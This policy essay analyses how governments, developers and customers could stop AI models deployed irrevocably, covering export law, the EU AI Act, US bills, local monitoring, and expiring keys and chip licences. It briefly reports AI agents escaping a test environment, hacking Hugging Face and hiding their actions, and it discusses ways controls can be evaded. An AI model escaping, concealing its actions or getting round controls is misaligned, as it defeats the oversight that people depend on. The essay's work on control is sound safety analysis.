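Export law fits model weights much better than hosted use. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" because they are the technology itself. A developer that ships a copy to a foreign customer is clearly exporting it, and the Commerce Department could require a licence first. A Biden-era rule would have put weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

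Once the copy has arrived, an order to the developer can stop only updates, support and new encryption keys. The government has even less power over published weights, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. American export law therefore gives the government its strongest authority in cases where an order can only prevent a delivery. Its authority is most doubtful when an order could stop a running model the same evening.

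A copy abroad is still subject to local law. If a French bank runs an air-gapped model, neither its American developer nor the Commerce Department can switch it off, but a French court could order the bank to do so and the police could seize the machines. Legal enforcement is slower than disabling an account, and the authorities would have to know that the copy exists. It also fails when the customer is the state. No other government could shut down an irrevocable deployment in a defence ministry without sabotage or war.

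### The European Commission's recall power

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission a power written specifically for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the EU as a whole.

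The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. They apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request up to 3 per cent of its global annual turnover.

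The European Commission is unlikely to start with a recall, because its AI Office describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and will use formal powers where those are not enough. This makes the European power slower than the American letter in an ordinary case, but more predictable.

For a hosted model, the provider can comply by ending the service in the EU. The meaning of recall is much less clear for weights that people have downloaded. The Act defines the recall of an AI *system* as a measure that aims to get the system back from its users, take it out of service or disable it. The definition does not mention models, but if the Commission applied it to them, the provider would have to try to stop existing copies as well as take down the download page.

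If the Commission asked Mistral to recall Large 4, Mistral could remove the files from its own pages, ask other sites to do the same, and probably make the hosting companies it licenses stop selling access. But it does not know everyone who has downloaded the weights for internal use, so it could only publish a warning and ask them to delete their copies. A recall would end most use through hosting companies but leave the private copies running.

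The Commission could hardly fine Mistral for failing to switch off downloaded copies of a model, since Mistral has no way to do so. It could, however, ask a provider to restrict a model to hosted use before anyone downloads it.

### American bills on dangerous models

Members of Congress want to replace improvised orders with explicit powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

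Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government testers inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately.

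Powers over a model's release don't affect copies that customers already have. The emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act could go further. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes them as a way "to stop dangerous models when they pose a serious and immediate danger" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and such a danger could arise long after release. But the bill regulates developers, and a developer can obey an order to halt a delivered copy only if it has kept the means to do so.

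An earlier text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July, shows how a law could cover the delivery of a model. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so handing weights to an air-gapped customer would count. It also lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so a regulator could judge the developer's loss of control before it happens. But the definition does not cover a customer that keeps running its own copy, because that customer is not making the model available to anyone else.

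Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would instead require developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down fully. A developer without these abilities could face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could face up to $20 million a day. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, the bill's sponsors also complained that Commerce had used export law "awkwardly" in June.

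If "fully" includes customers' copies, this bill would largely outlaw irrevocable deployments by the developers it covers. They could not publish weights, and could sell a model for an isolated machine only if the model needed an expiring permission to run. If the duty applies only to the developer's own service, it would not cover irrevocable deployments. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. A developer that gives its weights away could earn less than $500 million and be exempt, even though its models are the hardest to stop.

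| Power | Status in early December 2026 | What the government could do | Likely effect on copies that customers already run |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | Commerce used it in June; its legal basis is uncertain | Require a licence for foreigners' access | None abroad, apart from ending updates, support and keys |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | The provider has to try, but cannot reach private copies |
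| MONITOR Act | Bill | Refuse approval for a release | Probably none |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Block a dangerous model | Probably none, unless the developer can still stop them |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Block a release or order an emergency halt | A halt only where the developer can still stop them |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Order a shutdown and fine developers that cannot carry it out | Depends on whether the duty extends to delivered copies |

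For safety, the most useful reform would be to treat delivering a model's weights as a separate decision from releasing it as a hosted service. A regulator might reasonably approve hosted use but refuse irrevocable delivery, because wrongly approving delivery is much harder to correct.

### Pausing training and pausing use

No single government can stop every developer, so some people want governments to be able to slow AI down together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

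In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory to the data centre, check who buys them, and limit exports and production. Some chips would also have built-in limits, including licences that expire. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all of these mechanisms are ready, especially those that require new hardware, and that governments may lack the will to adopt them.

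They propose a pause on training, which prevents developers from making more capable models but leaves existing models running. A pause on use would stop models that people already rely on. Governments might want one if a widely used model had a dangerous fault, or if people were using it to design its successors faster than anyone could check them.

Irrevocable deployments seriously weaken any plan for a pause on use. Governments can pause the use of hosted models by ordering a small number of companies to stop running them, but pausing models on customers' premises requires the cooperation of every owner, or of every government that can compel an owner. A country that stays out of a pause agreement can keep using its copies and gain an advantage over countries that comply.

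They should do less damage to a pause on training, because a leading model takes a large and visible cluster of chips to train. Proposals often set a first threshold at 10^25 calculations for a training run. Suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. With 10,000 chips, reaching the threshold takes

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With 64 chips, which would fit in an ordinary server room, it would take more than 12 years. A customer with an irrevocable model and enough hardware to run it usually can't train a rival to the next generation of models. A group of governments could watch for the few sites that can.

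### Further training of delivered weights

A customer that starts from weights it already has can train them further while staying far below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on another 100 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^20 calculations, less than one sixteen-thousandth of the threshold.

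| Job (illustrative) | Calculations | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model up to the threshold | 10^25 | 29 days | 12 years |
| Further training of a delivered model, at 1 per cent of the threshold | 10^23 | 7 hours | 45 days |
| Further training of a delivered model on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 minutes | 6.5 hours |

A customer could use the smallest of these jobs to remove a model's refusals or to specialise it in a subject such as virology. Six weeks of further training might add considerably more skill, especially if the customer can check the model's answers automatically and reward the correct ones. Neither job is likely to produce a model far ahead of the best hosted ones, because developers spend vastly more on the same methods, but either could make a model more dangerous than it was on delivery.

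A law can also count the earlier training. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 calculations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning. On one reading, the Act would cover a customer from the first hour of further training a model already above the threshold. However, the duty to publish a safety framework applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, which excludes nearly every customer. Counting the calculations also does not help inspectors detect them. Inspectors can find a site with 10,000 chips from its power supply, but 64 chips in a ministry's basement look like any other servers.

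Encrypting a model's weights would help protect a training pause, because a customer that can run the model but cannot read its weights would find it much harder to retrain. An encrypted model that the developer cannot revoke therefore weakens the pause less than an open-weight model does, even though neither can be switched off remotely.

Some sovereign buyers will own large clusters. A government that buys 10,000 chips to serve a model to its officials has enough hardware to reach the 10^25 threshold in a month. Other governments could see the site but could not stop training there without the owner's consent or limits built into the chips. Buyers who reject a foreign-controlled off switch in the model will probably object to one in the hardware too.

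Models already in use can weaken a training pause indirectly, by helping researchers find more efficient training methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect such progress to make any fixed threshold outdated, and propose that experts lower it when a new model achieves the same performance with less computing power. The draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal centre limit capability growth and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Officials could check compliance with such a ban at a few large developers, but not in thousands of offices running their own copies of a model.

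When developers cannot switch off models they have already delivered, a pause on training is much more workable than a pause on use, as long as the goal is to prevent larger new models. A training pause would not stop customers from making delivered models more dangerous, and a longer pause would give them more time to try.

### One government's switch

The strongest reason to let a government act alone is speed. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who gave the administration's account of the June order, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. If a model were giving the public a working cyberweapon, waiting for an international agreement would be reckless. A company that earns money from a model should also not have the final say on whether it is too dangerous to sell. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that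 a government should be able to block models that independent assessors find unacceptably dangerous.

But he had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the June order, a private letter based on disputed evidence, offered little such protection. As Rozenshtein reports, the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Just Security notes that the choice of target made some observers suspect the government was singling out the company. Even if officials acted in good faith, foreign customers could not vote them out and had no say in the decision.

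Export law also made the order a poor safety measure, because it restricted access by nationality and a dangerous model is dangerous whoever uses it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, Fable 5 would have stayed available to every American, including criminals, while a hospital in London lost it. Such a power gives a government leverage over foreigners without necessarily protecting its own citizens. An emergency law should instead apply to the model itself, with published criteria and a quick independent review.

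Sharing the switch among governments would reduce the leverage any one of them holds, and need not make the public less safe. Suppose that a government acting alone recognises a dangerous model in time in 90 per cent of cases, and wrongly stops a safe one in 5 per cent. If three such governments judge independently and any two can order a stop, they miss 2.8 per cent of dangerous models instead of 10, and wrongly stop 0.7 per cent of safe ones instead of 5. Real governments would do worse, because they share intelligence and make the same mistakes, and one might withhold its vote to win a concession on something else. Agreement also takes time, and delay matters most in the emergencies that justify having a switch.

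A reasonable compromise would let the developer's home government stop a model on its own for a week or two, but require partner governments to agree to anything longer. The US government has little incentive to accept this while most leading developers are American. But the compromise would guard against the long cutoffs that buyers have most reason to fear, and so weaken the case for buying a model that nobody can stop.

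## Monitoring and stopping a model on the customer's premises

The customer running a model can still monitor it and turn it off when neither the developer nor a government can. The simplest substitute for remote shutdown is for customers to keep records, screen requests, investigate warnings and turn the model off when something goes wrong, as developers do for hosted models. Most customers have good reason to do this, since a faulty model usually harms them first. Whether these measures protect anyone else depends on the customer's skill and intentions.

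### From a log entry to a stop

Monitoring starts with a log, in which local software records who sent each request, which version of the model answered, and the text of the question and answer. If the model works as an agent, the log also needs every file it opened and every command it ran. The log should sit on a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the model or its users change old ones. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 sometimes tried to hide what they had done, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

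A common way to expose tampering with a log is to store with each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the stored one. A person who controls the machine could hide the change by recomputing every later hash, unless the customer regularly deposits the latest hash with an outsider. The hash reveals practically nothing about the conversations, so even a bank could hand it over.

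The next part is a classifier that screens requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Its settings determine how much review work it creates. If a ministry's staff send 100,000 requests a day and ten are harmful, a sensitive setting might catch 90 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of the others, producing about 509 alerts, of which 9 are real cases. A more tolerant setting might catch 60 per cent and wrongly flag 0.05 per cent, producing about 56 alerts, of which 6 are real. At five minutes an alert, the sensitive setting needs 42 hours of review a day and the tolerant one less than five. A customer with one reviewer must use the tolerant setting or leave most alerts unread.

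Alerts should go to a named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, because a warning sent to a shared mailbox could go unread until Monday. That person also needs authority to stop the model without first asking the manager whose work would halt.

The stop control has to be beyond the model's reach. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues for this in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He wants organisations to treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who may make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and he says an authorised person should always be able to pause the model or shut it down in the middle of a task. He cites a 1970s computer security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

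Every request can pass through a gateway, and closing the gateway stops new ones. An agent halfway through a task may have passwords to other systems and have started jobs on them, so the person stopping it has to cancel the passwords and end the jobs too. Cutting the power is the last resort. The model should have no account on any machine that controls the gateway, the passwords or the power.

The customer also has to decide what happens when the classifier crashes. The gateway can block every request until the classifier restarts, much as OpenAI's Control Room stops output when it fails, or it can let requests through unscreened. An office that drafts letters can easily wait, but an emergency department may not be able to.

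Microsoft also published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models in September 2026. Under the code, the models would never resist correction or shutdown, and would treat any breach of the code as a failure. The company was not yet using the code in training, but Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that a revised version, due towards the end of the year, will guide its models from 2027. Such training would make a local stop more dependable, but it is better to rely on controls outside the model because they still work if the training has failed.

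Nadella also warns against relying on one opaque model to watch another, which he calls "nested black boxes". Most classifiers are themselves opaque models, so the customer still needs logs that people can read and someone with time to read them.

### Safety functions in products for isolated sites

Google has offered Gemini for air-gapped sites since August 2025. SC Media reported that early customers for its on-premises versions included several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI. According to Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the US Defense Information Systems Agency has provisionally authorised Google's air-gapped services at Impact Level 6, the level for information classified as secret. That authorisation concerns the system's security and is not evidence that a model's answers are safe.

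The product includes several of the features a customer needs. Google lists local logging, audit logs, and monitoring with alerts, and a Google white paper also lists audit trails that nobody can alter and threat detection from its security subsidiary Mandiant. SiliconANGLE (2025) also mentions built-in tools to detect harmful content and enforce the customer's policies. Much of this is ordinary computer security, which can reveal an intruder but not a model that has begun to give bad advice.

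Customers decide how strict some of Gemini's filters are. In the hosted version, these filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and Google leaves them off by default. They are separate from the model, so they may block a prompt that gets past its training, though Google warns that they may miss some harmful content. If the filters work the same way on an isolated machine, a customer can run Gemini without the configurable ones, and Google will not know unless the customer shares its settings.

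Other suppliers leave at least as much to the customer. Microsoft makes customers who build their own AI applications on its cloud accountable for the safety systems in them. Microsoft says the rules for its online AI services require customers to detect fraudulent users and put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs. A cloud company can enforce such rules by closing an account, but it cannot cut off an isolated machine that way. Customers who download Mistral Large 4 have to add any screening themselves, and the monitor in Anthropic's Claude Gov cannot block anything.

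Suppliers can also impose duties by contract. Under Google's terms for the air-gapped system, customers who operate it themselves must install each new release within 30 days of notice. They must also restrict access to the models, keep access logs, and promptly report any breach that exposes or alters them. A customer that violates these security rules may immediately lose the right to use the models, and every customer must delete its copies when the subscription ends.

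These terms are useful, but they mainly protect Google's property. The clause on security incidents would cover a stolen model, but not a model that gives dangerous answers. The 30-day rule is better for public safety, since it limits how long a customer may keep using a version with a known weakness. But Google can only enforce the rule if it finds out that a customer has missed the deadline, and if the machine is isolated, Google may have no way to exercise its right to suspend use except by writing to the customer and telling them to stop.

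### What a developer can learn without seeing the data

A customer that will not share its conversations can still share other evidence, even from an air-gapped site. Someone can carry the evidence out on a drive, or the customer can send it through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction.

| What leaves the site | What it can show the developer | What it cannot show |
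|---|---|---|
| Counts of requests, alerts and stops | Unusual rises, including small ones at many sites | What anyone asked, or whether the counts are honest |
| Signed summaries of versions, settings and incidents | Which machine signed the summary, and that nobody has altered it since | Anything the local software did not record |
| Samples that the customer agrees to release | How a particular failure or jailbreak works | Anything the customer withholds |
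| Attested proof that the screening software is running | Which software and settings that machine loaded | Whether the answers did harm, or what other machines are doing |

A developer can detect an attack spread across many sites from daily counts of flagged requests, without reading the requests themselves. Suppose 25 sites each flag about 100 requests a day, with random variation of about 10 either way. An attacker who makes 10 extra attempts a day at each site will not stand out at any of them. Across all 25 sites, the normal total is 2,500 with a variation of about 50, so the 250 extra attempts are five times the usual variation. Real counts vary more because of holidays and new software, so an attack might have to be larger to be noticed. A sudden rise in use at a defence ministry may also reveal an operation, so the ministry may want to delay or round its counts.

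A customer that chooses its own samples can choose harmless ones, so it is better for the developer to pick record numbers at random after the customer has deposited the hash of its log. The customer can then refuse to release a record but cannot replace it with a harmless one. Random samples are still better for understanding a known problem than for discovering a new one, because they can miss rare harms. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 500 random records have only a 39 per cent chance of including a harmful one. Raising that to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 records, more than most hospitals or ministries would release.

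In attestation, hardware signs a report of the software it is running. Google already points customers of its connected on-premises Gemini to this technique as a way to protect weights and prompts. Attestation could also prove that a classifier is running at an agreed setting, but it has limits. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a theoretical scheme in which the people an AI agent affects decide whether it may keep running. The scheme separates facts that hardware can prove, such as which model ran and how much computing it used, from findings of harm, which others must be able to challenge. A customer with a readable copy of the weights could also run a second, unscreened copy elsewhere, and the first machine's report would still be true.

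Buyers want some of this evidence for themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Sovereign AI* (2026) argues that sovereignty requires proof that a buyer's controls work. A bank that already produces signed summaries for its own auditors could, at little extra cost, send the developer a version without customer data.

### Users' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some users to monitor their systems and, in some cases, stop them. Article 26 covers organisations that use high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits. They must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to exercise it, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and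 the authorities without undue delay. They must report a serious incident immediately, first to the supplier and then to the authorities. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed both by amending the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and to high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws from 2 August 2028 (law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

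Even after these dates, the duties will not cover many of the deployments that most worry safety planners. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a model that only drafts letters is not high-risk. High-risk systems already on the market before the deadline are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although public authorities have a separate deadline. A company could therefore buy an isolated system in 2027, keep its design unchanged, and use it for years without taking on these duties.

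### A hospital network's dosing assistant

A hypothetical hospital accident shows how local control would work at its best. In this example, a network of hospitals uses an air-gapped model to advise doctors and pharmacists on doses. Google's air-gapped terms forbid clinical use of its generative AI, including Gemini, so the network uses a supplier that allows it. A hospital that ignored such a ban would have a strong reason to keep quiet about any fault.

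A model's weights do not change on their own, so if its advice suddenly gets worse, the likely cause is a new version, new instructions, or a change to a drug database it uses. In this example, the network has installed a new version from a drive, and that version sometimes ignores poor kidney function when it recommends a dose of a common antibiotic. The error occurs in one of every 2,000 dosing answers. Staff ask 200 dosing questions a day, so it happens about once every ten days.

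The classifier will probably miss a recommendation for an overdose, because it reads like any other medical answer. A simpler program that compares every recommended dose with the pharmacy's own table of safe limits would do better. Without such a program, the network depends on its pharmacists. If they notice 80 per cent of the errors, and somebody recognises the pattern at the third one they notice, recognising it will take an average of 37.5 days, and an average of 0.75 errors will get past them in that time.

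Stopping the model is quick by comparison. The pharmacist on duty blocks dosing questions at the gateway and staff go back to their dose tables, while the model can still schedule appointments. This could easily take less time than OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, which took about a day. Stopping the model does not withdraw advice it has already given, so staff also have to search the log for every time it has recommended the antibiotic since the update and check on those patients. If they have kept the old version, they can ask both versions the same questions to confirm the cause, then return to the old one.

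Even with an air gap, the hospital network can report the error to its supplier by telephone, and the supplier knows its other customers and can warn them. Google's terms treat a model's answers as the customer's own data, and similar terms would let the network share the faulty answers after removing anything that identified patients. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning. Either way, each hospital has to act on the warning itself.

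Suppose 20 such networks installed the same version on the same day. If each has to discover the fault alone, about 15 errors will get past pharmacists before all the networks have found it. If they pool their reports, they will have three reports within two days on average, and fewer than one error will get through across all 20. Sharing incident reports therefore matters far more here than stopping a model minutes faster.

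A hospital may hesitate to share an error that could lead to a lawsuit. Nadella wants organisations to promptly tell the people affected, and to have a way to tell the rest of the industry which controls failed. The AI Act would require part of this, but dosing software usually counts as a medical device, so the 2028 date would probably apply. European device law already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, but they cannot report faults they don't know about. If the hospital built the assistant itself from a general-purpose model, there may be no outside manufacturer to tell.

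### Accidents, misuse and missing staff

The hospital wanted to find the fault and had pharmacists who could recognise it. Local control is much less reliable when the customer doesn't want to find faults or has no staff who can recognise them.

| Source of the harm | Does the customer want to stop it? | What local control can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives faulty advice | Yes | Stop it quickly, once skilled staff notice |
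| An employee misuses the model | Usually | Identify and block that person |
| A thief uses a stolen password | Yes | Block the account, if someone reads the alerts |
| An attacker divides the work among several customers | Yes | Very little, because each customer sees only a part |
| An agent acts against its instructions | Yes | Stop it, if the controls are beyond its reach |
| The organisation's leaders misuse the model | No | Almost nothing |

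The customer may handle a misbehaving employee better than a developer would, because it knows who sent each request and can block that person without taking the model away from everyone else.

Staffing is a harder problem for small customers. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. A large bank already has such a team, but a town council or a small hospital probably doesn't. Its stop button is of little use at night if nobody there can tell whether an alert is serious.

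A shared monitoring centre would let customers share specialists and detect problems that only show up across many sites. A national health service, for instance, could receive alerts from all its hospitals, employ a few specialists and compare cases, without sending anything to a foreign developer. The centre could advise a hospital to stop its model but leave the decision to the hospital, so a buyer who fears a foreign cutoff would have little reason to object. But the centre would hold sensitive data from many places, which would make it attractive to thieves, and competing companies may be less willing than public hospitals to pool their records.

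None of these measures works against an organisation that misuses its own model. If a security agency uses a model against journalists, the log may record every request, but the person who receives the alerts works for the agency. The agency can raise the classifier's threshold, ignore the warnings or delete the log. An outsider who holds an earlier hash of the log could later prove that someone had changed the records, but only if the agency let them inspect what was left. An employee might leak the evidence, as has happened in other scandals, but safety planners cannot count on it.

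Nadella's comparison with insider risk does not cover this case. Companies control insiders to protect themselves, and his proposal likewise gives the organisation that uses the model authority over it. That is sensible advice for a company worried about its AI, but it does not protect anyone else from the company.

Developers could reasonably accept local control for a hospital, where the most likely danger is an accident that the staff want to prevent. They should be far more cautious with armed forces and intelligence agencies, which are among the most eager buyers of AI that no developer can switch off. Many of these customers have excellent technical staff and would handle an accident well, but they can also do exceptional harm on purpose. The AI Act exempts much of what they do, and secrecy makes it unlikely that anyone outside would find out in time.

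## Encrypted weights and chips that need a renewed licence

Local monitoring fails when the organisation running the model is the one misusing it. To stop the model then, a developer needs a control that works on the customer's hardware without the customer's cooperation. One option is to encrypt the weights with a key that expires. Another is to build chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. Both methods still work if the customer disconnects the hardware from the network, because the permission to run expires on its own. An expired key disables only one model, while an expired chip licence disables everything on the chip, including other developers' models.

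### How a chip gets the key to a model

When a server with an encrypted model starts up, the weights on its disk are unreadable. To get the key to decrypt them, the server has to prove what software it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of 20 ways to control AI through its hardware, describes how Nvidia's H100 chip provides this proof. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each chip at the factory. At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware, the built-in software that runs it, carries a valid signature. It then produces a signed report called an attestation.

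The server sends the report to a key service run by the developer or a partner. The service compares the report with a list of approved software and checks that the customer may still use the model. If both checks pass, it sends the key in a form that only that chip can open. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, which even the machine's owner can't read.

An expired key does not by itself stop a running model, because the chip no longer needs the key once the weights are in memory. The approved software must therefore include a timer that erases the weights when the permission runs out. If a customer ran software without the timer, the chip would produce a different report and the service would refuse the key. The timer also needs a clock that the customer cannot set back.

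Encryption is useful even if the key never expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their proposed chips could log every device that receives a model's weights from them. A developer could then confirm that a model had never left a set of approved machines or run without its safeguards. But the chip could not reliably detect misuse. If someone uses a model to search a computer system for vulnerabilities, the chip cannot determine whether they intend to repair the flaws or exploit them.

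Products already on sale use part of this process, including the attested hardware that Google directs customers of its connected on-premises Gemini to. Their suppliers promise secrecy, but a buyer can't tell from that promise whether the supplier could refuse to issue the next key. A product with no remote shutdown can satisfy both a bank that wants to keep its prompts private and a developer that wants to prevent theft.

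The protection is also weaker on a customer's premises than in a cloud company's data centre. According to Ansari, researchers repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from SGX, Intel's earlier system of protected memory, and suppliers of such systems generally do not claim that their products withstand sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap when the possible attacker owns the building where the machine is kept, though it is acceptable in a guarded building owned by someone the developer trusts.

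Large models need many chips, and in April 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that protected computing did not yet work across several AI chips at once. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support this, and Amazon was working on network cards to encrypt all traffic between servers. Ansari repeats the limitation a year later but cites the 2025 report for it, so the limitation may no longer hold.

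### Licence, meter and throttle

A chip licence controls the machine instead of the model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) sketched an early version. Every high-end data centre chip would carry a security module that blocked the chip if it lacked up-to-date firmware or, where required, a valid operating licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into a licence, a meter and a throttle, following earlier work by Kulp and others at RAND, an American research organisation.

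The licence is a small file that states how much work a chip may do. The issuer signs it, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can change. The meter can measure the work in hours, energy, calculations or data moved to memory. When the allowance runs out, the throttle slows the chip or stops it.

How long a customer can keep using a chip after being refused a renewal depends partly on what the chip's meter counts. If it counts calculations, an allowance that lasts 30 days at full load will last 300 days at a tenth of capacity, so someone who wants a dangerous model for a few important jobs can easily ration the allowance. A meter that counts hours avoids this problem but needs the same kind of protected clock as an expiring key.

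Buyers already accept some locked hardware. Intel sells licences, called Intel On Demand, that unlock extra functions in some of its processors. This is evidence that the technique works commercially, but weaker evidence that buyers would accept a chip that can stop working altogether, because a company that doesn't pay Intel loses only the extra functions.

### A licence delivered as a firmware update

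Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out to design the simplest licensing system that could work on existing chips. Each licence names one chip, has a serial number, and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The example in the paper allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use them up in

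10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

At start-up, the chip checks for a licence that carries the chip's identity, a valid signature and a higher serial number than any it has used before. It records the number permanently, so the owner can't reuse the licence, and works normally until the allowance reaches zero. It then stops working until it receives another licence.

The permanent record may limit how short the licences can be. Petrie guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds of spare bits in suitable memory. If a chip had 100 spare bits and used one for each licence, it could accept a new licence only every 18 days over a five-year life. A chip with too little memory could instead create a new request each time it starts and wait for a signed reply.

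This system can work at an air-gapped site. The owner collects the chips' identity numbers, emails them to the regulator from another computer, and carries the licences in on a drive. But an owner could save up licences. A ministry with twelve unused 30-day licences could keep its model running for about a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator demand signed proof that the chips have used their old licences before it grants new ones.

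Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could build a trial version in three months and put a working system on new and existing chips within a year. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. Owners of existing chips would have to install the update, but most would have little reason to do so voluntarily. Petrie suggested requiring the update for easier access to future chips or for warranty coverage.

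### A chip that slows to 1 per cent

In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip without a valid licence keeps 1 per cent of its performance. The owner could still retrieve data or finish a small job, but the slowdown would make a service for thousands of officials useless, or delay a large training run almost indefinitely.

Throttling a model is a poor defence against someone who needs only a few answers. If an answer normally takes 20 seconds, a hundredfold slowdown stretches that to about 33 minutes. An attacker looking for one missing step in making a weapon would wait that long. A complete stop is therefore safer when the danger lies in what the model knows, though a throttle may be enough when the danger comes from large-scale use.

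### A guard processor that applies rules

Under Petrie and colleagues' flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a chip with a guard processor in a sealed enclosure could require a current licence only for particular kinds of work, such as jobs above a certain amount of computing power. When the licence expired, the chip could fall back on a short list of strict rules instead of stopping. A hospital might then be unable to retrain its model but still able to run the approved version.

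Most buyers would accept this much more readily than a chip that stops working altogether. It also requires the most from the hardware, because the guard processor has to identify what kind of job the chip is running. Petrie and colleagues concluded that their original idea, in which the chip would enforce rules automatically without reporting anything to the authorities, was probably not feasible. Early versions would need occasional inspections and a register of each chip's owner and location, which few defence ministries would accept.

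The same hardware could be set up to prove how its owner had used it but not to block anything. Petrie and colleagues point out that this would give governments no new means of coercion. It would also give developers no way to stop a model.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

If a single processor guards the chip, an attacker has only one target to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip instead. Each block controls an essential function, such as addition or data routing. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the parts they control.

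Each block creates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, usually through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature, adds the permitted amount to its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the function it controls, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The blocks would take up little of the chip. Each needs at most about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them need 400 million. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, which makes the added area

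400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would be barely enough once designers add protection against attackers who study or disturb the circuit from outside. But even blocks three times as large would take up only 1.5 per cent of the chip. The main costs would be design, testing and persuading customers to trust the result.

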